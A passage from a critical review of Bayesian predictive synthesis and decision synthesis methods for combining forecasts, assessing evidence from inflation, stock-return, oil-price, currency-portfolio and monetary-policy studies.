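For inflation, with a correlation of zero, BPS had a point error 13 to 16 per cent larger than equal weights, but its log score was about 30 points higher. The density gain therefore depends very little on better point forecasts. It must come from wider or better-timed densities, especially during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, when BPS made most of its gains. In the middle of the test period, BPS did worse than equal weights.

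The better setting also differed by target, with a high correlation giving better point forecasts for inflation and a correlation of zero giving much better ones for unemployment. The supplement attributes the unemployment result to faster adaptation, but elsewhere the paper defines this setting as the assumed correlation between forecasters, which does not control how fast the weights adapt. A decision maker in 2010 would have had little basis for choosing between 0 and 0.99. Estimating the correlation from the forecasters' past reports might have helped.

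When Johnson and colleagues enlarged the panel from 16 to 20 forecasters and kept the high correlation, the reduction in inflation error shrank from about 8 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. The log score gain barely changed, at about 30 points. This is further evidence that the density result is more robust than the reduction in error.

The study leaves out standard BPS as a benchmark because that method cannot handle missing forecasts. This is a fair reason, but the study therefore tests the regression and the new treatment of missing forecasts together. Standard BPS with simple imputations for the missing forecasts would have been an imperfect but informative benchmark.

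### Tests that BPS lost

Bernaciak and Griffin's own method keeps the weights convex and lets them change quickly. At its simplest, agent $k$'s weight depends on its past log scores, discounted by a factor $\alpha$:

$$w_{tk} \propto \exp\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \alpha^{\,i-1} \log h_{t-i,k}(y_{t-i})\Big\}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is BMA with equal prior probabilities. Lower values stop the weights from collapsing onto one agent. If one agent's log score exceeds another's by 0.1 every period, its odds under BMA grow without limit, but with $\alpha = 0.9$ its discounted lead never exceeds 1, so the odds stay below 2.72 to one.

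A second layer removes most of the need to choose $\alpha$. The method runs many versions with different discount factors and weights them by their own discounted scores. In calm periods it gives more weight to versions with a long memory, and after a sudden change it shifts weight towards those with a short one. The calculation uses only sums and products, so it needs no simulation.

Bernaciak and Griffin compared this method with BPS on simulated data and exchange rates. The table gives mean log scores per period, where higher is better.

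| Method | Simulation | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of discounting | −0.42 | 22.15 |
| Average of recent best agents | −0.52 | 22.10 |
| DeCo | −0.57 | 18.31 |
| BPS | −0.73 | 21.6 |

In the simulation, the outcome fluctuates around a level that jumps between −1, 0 and 1. Each of 20 agents assumes a different fixed level, evenly spaced from −2 to 2. At any time some agent is nearly right, so the task is to find that agent quickly. Bernaciak and Griffin gave BPS a discount factor of 0.95, which makes it adapt too slowly when levels sometimes last just ten periods. BMA did far worse, at −4.34, because it soon settled on one agent.

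The design favors discounting, because the agents share no lasting bias that an intercept could remove. Bernaciak and Griffin also ran BPS only once because of the computing time, but ran the other methods ten times. However, they tuned BPS with hindsight over the whole sample, while they tuned their own method on only the first 250 of about 2,000 periods.

McAlinn and West report the opposite result from their own simulations, in which the true model switched at random among their four inflation agents. BPS had a one-step point error nearly 20 per cent better than that of the best agent or rival method. BPS can therefore forecast well despite switching, but it has more trouble when the jumps are large and frequent and there are many agents.

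Bernaciak and Griffin also tested BPS on nine monthly exchange rates against the dollar, combining 32 models with data from 1989 to 2020. Exchange rates are hard to predict, and the joint regression needs an intercept and 32 coefficients for each rate, 297 in all. A random walk, which forecasts no change, scored 21.77 with a volatility estimated from recent months. Higher scores are better, and BPS scored lower than this even with the best of the several settings they tried. A prior that shrank most coefficients towards zero might have helped, but they did not test one.

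BPS and discounted weights seem to suit different problems. Bernaciak and Griffin recommend discounted weights when there are many agents, different agents do well at different times, and the agents share no common bias. The inflation data have the opposite features, with only four agents, which sometimes all miss in the same direction. BPS performed best on these data, and the discounted weights did worse than a simple average of two or three agents.

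### Strength of the benchmarks

Only the US inflation study compares BPS with several simple combinations of the same complete set of agents. The six-series study compares it with BMA, the GDP study with averages of a different set of models, and the survey study with equal weights, using various adjustments for missing reports. None of the studies includes a pool with an intercept or a variance learned from its own past errors. This omission matters most for density forecasts, where the gains are largest and much of the improvement comes from widening densities that were too narrow.

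The samples are also smaller than the number of forecasts suggests. Three of the four studies by McAlinn and various co-authors include the financial crisis of 2008, and BPS made much of its gain during or after it. These three studies cover much of the same period in the US, so their results are not independent. The survey study adds the pandemic and the inflation surge in the euro area. On US data for the same years, Masuda and Irie found that BPS with the original discount factors adapted slowly, so its success in one crisis evidently does not guarantee success in another.

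There is even less real-time evidence. The survey forecasts were made in real time, but McAlinn and West used revised data, and neither the six-series study nor the GDP study describes using figures as first published. Revisions affect BPS by changing both the agents' forecasts and the outcomes used to estimate the regression's intercept and coefficients.

### Which feature brings the gain

The published comparisons mostly test negative weights, the intercept and drifting coefficients together, although a decision maker could adopt any of them without the others. McAlinn and West credit the quick adaptation of the coefficients, but none of the studies by McAlinn and co-authors refits the regression with non-negative coefficients or without an intercept.

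Time variation has been tested most directly, and the results for euro-area growth do not favour it. Chernis's forecasts got worse when the intercept and coefficients were allowed to drift, and a regression with constant coefficients remained competitive in the later work on tree-based weights. The evidence for negative weights is limited to the signs of some coefficients, and the evidence for the intercept is limited to its movements in bad years and the six dates on which the inflation forecast rose above every agent's.

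The US inflation data would be a good place to start, since two teams have already obtained nearly the same result with them. Three more versions of the regression would be enough: one with non-negative coefficients and a free intercept, one with free coefficients and no intercept, and one with free coefficients and a free intercept that all stay constant over time. If the first did as well as full BPS, there would be little reason to allow negative weights in that application, and the intercept would be the more likely explanation for the forecasts outside the agents' range.

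## The record in finance, oil prices and decisions

Inflation this quarter is a good predictor of inflation next quarter, but returns on shares and currencies are much harder to predict. *150 Years of Return Predictability Around the World* (2022), which covers 16 countries and three types of asset, concludes that there is little hope of predicting returns from ratios such as that of dividends to prices.

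When signals are weak, the error from estimating flexible weights can exceed the gain from using them. Suppose that ten agents could together explain 1 per cent of the variance of monthly returns if the decision maker knew the best coefficients. Estimating ten coefficients and an intercept with a discount factor of 0.99 adds about 5.5 per cent to the error variance. Without a strong prior, the combination would forecast worse than the average past return.

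### Stock returns by industry

Bianchi and McAlinn (2018), in *Large-Scale Dynamic Predictive Regressions*, use BPS to forecast stock returns in excess of the risk-free rate for ten US industries. They have more than 80 predictors, too many for one reliable regression, so they sort them into ten groups. Eight groups contain financial ratios for the firms in an industry, such as measures of valuation, profitability and liquidity. The other two contain financial and macroeconomic variables for the whole economy. They fit a separate regression with drifting coefficients to each group to produce a density forecast. BPS then combines the ten forecasts, treating each as coming from a separate agent.

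The synthesis has only 11 coefficients, however many predictors each group contains, and every group keeps an economic meaning. Two common alternatives are the lasso, which sets the coefficients of many predictors to exactly zero, and principal components, which replace the predictors with a few common factors that can be hard to interpret. For stock returns, Bianchi and McAlinn centre the prior for the synthesis coefficients on zero instead of equal weights. This suits weak signals, because a decision maker with no data would forecast an excess return of zero.

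The data start in 1970, and the test runs from mid-2000 to 2015. The table gives root mean squared errors for five of the industries. The last column is a rough estimate of the error for a much simpler forecast and does not come from the study.

| Industry | Historical average | Equal weights | BMA | BPS | Repeating the latest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer durables | 0.308 | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.154 | 0.13 |
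| Energy | 0.214 | 0.121 | 0.123 | 0.105 | 0.09 |
| High technology | 0.289 | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.121 | 0.12 |
| Health | 0.171 | 0.083 | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.07 |
| Shops | 0.232 | 0.114 | 0.131 | 0.108 | 0.09 |

In all ten industries, BPS's error was 4 to 15 per cent lower than that of equal weights. Its total log score was also higher than every rival's in every industry, by at least 18 points over about 15 years.

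The gain over the historical average is suspiciously large. Halving the error for consumer durables means explaining about three quarters of the variance of returns, which nobody can do a month ahead. The likely reason is that the target is a twelve-month return, so eleven of the months have already passed when the forecaster makes a one-month-ahead forecast. Bianchi and McAlinn sometimes describe the target as monthly returns and sometimes as year-on-year returns measured each month, but the historical average's error of 31 per cent is far too large for one month and plausible for a year.

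A forecaster could then do well by repeating the latest twelve-month return. If monthly returns are independent with variance $s^2$, the twelve-month return has variance $12s^2$. Each month, it drops one monthly return and adds another, so repeating the last value gives an error variance of $2s^2$. The error is about $\sqrt{2/12} = 0.41$ times that of the historical average, which gives the last column of the table. By this estimate, the repeated value would have matched or beaten BPS in all five industries. The study doesn't include this benchmark, so its results are better evidence that BPS combines these agents well than that it can predict returns.

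Bianchi and McAlinn also calculate what the forecasts would be worth to an investor who divides money between one industry and a risk-free asset. They compare certainty equivalents, the risk-free returns that the investor would find as good as the risky ones. When the investor could not sell short, equal weights gave a certainty equivalent between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points a year lower than BPS did, and BMA did slightly better than BPS in energy. When the investor could sell short, BPS beat equal weights and BMA by more in most industries, but lost to both in the residual group that includes banks and construction, where BMA was ahead by 5.5 percentage points. BPS had the better log score in both cases where BMA won, so a better density forecast did not always lead to a better portfolio.

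The size of these gains is doubtful. If the investor's monthly gain is the same year-on-year return, most of it comes from months before the investment. The calculation also leaves out trading costs, which matter for an investor who changes position every month.

Bianchi and McAlinn defend unrestricted weights, which can be negative, partly by analogy with investment, where a portfolio that can hold short positions may improve on one that cannot. In the same study, however, banning short sales raised the certainty equivalent by more than one percentage point a year on average. They accept the usual explanation, that the ban limits the damage from estimation error. Limits on forecast weights can help for the same reason.

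The study reports a negative coefficient only in a second exercise, which combines eight groups of macroeconomic variables to forecast US inflation from 2001 to 2015. After the dot-com crash, BPS gave a sizeable negative coefficient to the agent based on orders and inventories, on which BMA had put almost all its weight. BPS's error was 25 per cent lower than BMA's, but only 8 per cent lower than that of the best single agent, which used prices. The study does not show how much of that 8 per cent depended on the negative coefficient.

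### The price of oil

Oil prices have sudden breaks and long swings, so the best forecasting model is likely to change. In *Quantifying Time-Varying Forecast Uncertainty and Risk for the Real Price of Oil*, Aastveit, Cross and van Dijk (2023) combined six models using a method based on BPS that lets the weights, the models' biases and the dependence between the models change over time. They reported better point and density forecasts than standard benchmarks.

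*Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (Luo, Kang and Luo, 2025) tests a method with convex weights on the same six models, with data extended to August 2024. The weights are a softmax of hidden scores that change over time. The scores depend partly on diversity, so a model gains weight if its forecasts differ from the others'. Regression synthesis might instead give a near-duplicate model a negative coefficient.

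Luo and colleagues' method forecast oil prices better at every horizon than equal weights, BMA and the same method without its diversity term. Weights that change over time can therefore help forecast oil prices even when they are convex. The benchmarks they name do not include BPS, so the comparison does not show whether negative weights and an intercept would have helped further. An intercept could matter when the price collapses, because models that rely on past prices may then all forecast too high.

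### Weighting models by their decisions

The model with the best forecasts may not lead to the best decisions. An investor who holds three currencies needs to know how they will move together, and a model can have a high overall log score but forecast this badly. *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (Tallman and West, 2023) extends mixture synthesis so that a model's weight also depends on the decision it leads to.

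Each model $j$ has a forecast density $p_j(y)$ and recommends the decision $x_j$ that would be best if the decision maker used that model alone. A score $s_j(y, x_j)$ measures how well this decision would turn out if the outcome were $y$. Decision synthesis combines the forecasts and scores as

$$f(y, j) \;\propto\; \pi_j\, \exp\{\tau\, s_j(y, x_j)\}\; p_j(y),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the model's initial weight, based on its past forecasts and decisions, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With several goals, $s_j$ and $\tau$ become lists with one entry per goal. As in Johnson and West's mixtures, the models include a diffuse baseline and no weight can be negative.

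To choose $\tau$, the decision maker calculates the expected score under the initial weights, then sets a slightly higher target. The formula gives the distribution that meets this target and is closest to the initial mixture in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This procedure is called entropic tilting. For a small improvement $\epsilon$ in a single score, $\tau$ is approximately $\epsilon$ divided by the variance of the score.

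Suppose two models have equal initial weights and the score is the portfolio's daily return. Model 1 expects its recommended portfolio to return 0.1 per cent and model 2 expects 0.2 per cent from its own. Both returns are normal with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The expected score is 0.15, and the decision maker sets a target of 0.20. This gives $\tau = 0.05$, with two effects:

- The weight of model 2 rises from 0.500 to 0.501.
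- Each model's expected return rises by 0.05, to 0.15 for model 1 and 0.25 for model 2.

Almost all the improvement comes from assuming better returns rather than from favouring the better model. This is a serious objection to the method, because wanting a higher return is no evidence that it will occur. Standard decision theory keeps beliefs about outcomes separate from preferences over them. Similarly, a second score that penalises distance from a target return narrows the forecast distribution, so the portfolio looks less risky than the models imply.

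Tallman and West acknowledge that the result "is not a traditional predictive distribution". They argue that the initial mixture is itself only one imperfect choice, and that small changes to it may lead to better decisions. Only the results the decision maker actually obtains can show whether such changes help, because the method raises expected scores by construction.

In the simplest test of decision synthesis, a stylised central bank sets one interest rate to bring inflation to a target without moving the rate too far. Three regressions, fitted to ten simulated observations, imply different rates. On a scale where the best possible rate has a loss of 0.41, decision synthesis had a loss of 0.47, equal weights 0.58 and BMA 1.21. Equal weights, which were also the initial weights for decision synthesis, therefore achieved about 85 per cent of its improvement over BMA. A single set of ten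 observations is too little evidence that decision synthesis does better than equal weights.

### Currency portfolios

Tallman and West then apply the method to a portfolio of 13 currencies and market indices, rebalanced daily. The six models are vector autoregressions that differ in how fast their volatility estimates adapt and in their portfolios' target returns. From January 2009 to March 2010, decision synthesis had a higher cumulative return than BMA and a higher Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its standard deviation).

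The test covers only 15 months, and much of the gain came from selling the euro short as the euro-area debt crisis developed. Decision synthesis also had a daily return target of between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, compared with 0.1 for BMA, so part of its higher return reflects the higher target. The Sharpe ratio adjusts for the extra volatility, but it does not show whether the gain would hold outside that crisis.

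Tallman and West (2024) ran a longer test on nine currencies against the dollar in *Predictive Decision Synthesis for Portfolios*. They started with 27 combinations of model and target return, selected seven that did well from 2015 to 2018, and tested them on data from 2019 to 2021. They excluded 15 January 2015 because the Swiss franc's rise of nearly 30 per cent that day would have dominated the selection. This is understandable, but days like that are a large part of the risk in a currency portfolio.

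In the first version of the test, decision synthesis beat ordinary BMA but not BMA with a doubled target return. Tallman and West conclude that most of the gain came from the higher target. In the second version, they rescaled the scores to account for how much each varies. Returns rose sharply, but the target return reached almost 0.35 per cent a day, or about 140 per cent a year with compounding.

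They then limited the average increase in the daily target to 0.05 or 0.10 percentage points. The table shows annualised Sharpe ratios for this third version. The ranges cover six settings for the desired improvement in the score.

| Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | 2.17 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Decision synthesis, limit of 0.05 | 2.19 to 2.21 | 0.13 to 0.26 | 1.84 to 1.98 |
| Decision synthesis, limit of 0.10 | 2.12 to 2.16 | 0.14 to 0.18 | 2.24 to 2.34 |

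After this adjustment for risk, decision synthesis and BMA were about equal in 2019 and 2020, so all of the advantage comes from 2021. A Sharpe ratio estimated from a single year has a standard error of about 1. A gap of 1.1 between the two ratios would be about 2.5 standard errors if the portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.9, but only about 1.1 standard errors if the correlation were 0.5. Even a gap of 2.5 standard errors is weaker evidence when it comes from the best of three years.

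The third version also uses hindsight, because Tallman and West chose the constant that enforces the limit by averaging over the test period, which an investor in 2019 could not have done. The yearly figures compare decision synthesis only with ordinary BMA, although BMA with a higher target was the stronger competitor in the first version.

Neither portfolio study deducts trading costs. The investor trades every day, and in the first study decision synthesis changed its positions somewhat more than BMA did. If the investor traded half the portfolio's value each day at a cost of 0.01 per cent of the amount traded, the loss would be about 1.3 per cent a year. Large short positions could make the trades and their costs several times bigger. Tallman and West leave turnover to future work in both papers, though a score that penalised it would fit easily into the method.

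The studies also report no log scores for the combined forecasts, so they cannot show whether better densities produced the better portfolios. Johnson and West did find a small gain in forecasting the euro, but they did not turn the forecasts into trades.

### Setting interest rates

Chernis, Koop and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Synthesis in Monetary Policy*, apply the method to the decisions of the US Federal Reserve. Each quarter, the decision maker chooses a path for the interest rate over the next eight quarters. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

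$$U = -\sum_{h=1}^{8}\Big\{\theta\,(y_h-2)^2 + (1-\theta)(g_h-2.5)^2 + (x_h-x_{h-1})^2\Big\},$$

where $y_h$ is inflation, $g_h$ is GDP growth and $x_h$ is the interest rate, all in per cent. The first two terms penalise departures from targets of 2 per cent inflation and 2.5 per cent growth, with $\theta$ setting their relative importance. The last term penalises abrupt changes in the rate.

Two vector autoregressions supply the forecasts. The smaller one uses GDP, prices and the interest rate, and the larger one adds investment, share prices and a measure of credit risk. The choice of interest rate affects inflation and growth, so each model has to forecast them separately for every rate path under consideration. This wasn't necessary in the currency studies, because the investor was too small to affect prices.

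The models also forecast the interest rate itself, and Chernis and colleagues use this to adjust the weights:

$$\pi_j(x) \;\propto\; \pi_j\, p_j(x),$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the density that model $j$ gives to the proposed path. If the smaller model gives a path three times the density that the larger one does, the odds on the smaller model triple. A path that both models consider very unlikely shifts weight to the diffuse baseline. This responds to an old objection by the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under past policy may fail. The weights favour models for which the proposed policy is not unusual.

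Chernis and colleagues calculated what decision synthesis and BMA would have recommended each quarter from 1992. At the start of the financial crisis, BMA recommended huge rate cuts, then repeatedly recommended increases. Decision synthesis recommended faster cuts than the Federal Reserve made, but by 2010 its recommendations were close to actual policy. From 2014 the two methods mostly gave similar recommendations, which often differed from the Federal Reserve's decisions, usually recommending cuts while actual rates rose. During the inflation that followed the pandemic, decision synthesis recommended higher rates than BMA did, though it still recommended cuts throughout 2023 and 2024.

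The scoring of decisions did little to make the advice more moderate. Chernis and colleagues found that tilting changed the model weights only slightly, as in the two-model example above, while the adjustment for the plausibility of the rate path changed them a lot. Discounting old data also mattered. BMA put virtually all its weight on the larger model once the crisis began, but decision synthesis favoured the smaller model for most of the period from 1997 to 2017. BMA with discounting and the plausibility adjustment might have given much the same advice.

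Decision synthesis had a higher expected utility than BMA in almost every quarter. This is weak evidence of better policy, because each method calculated expected utility from its own forecasts. The forecasts from decision synthesis already lean towards inflation and growth near their targets, which raises the expected utility of the policy it recommends. Nobody can observe what would have happened under either method's advice, since the Federal Reserve did not follow it. Agreement with the Federal Reserve's actual decisions would not show that the advice was good either, as Chernis and colleagues recognise, because those decisions were not necessarily good.

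An analyst could still test part of the method directly by giving both methods the interest rates that the Federal Reserve actually set and scoring the resulting forecasts of inflation and growth against what happened. This would show whether the tilt towards desirable outcomes had made the forecasts less accurate, though not which policy was best.
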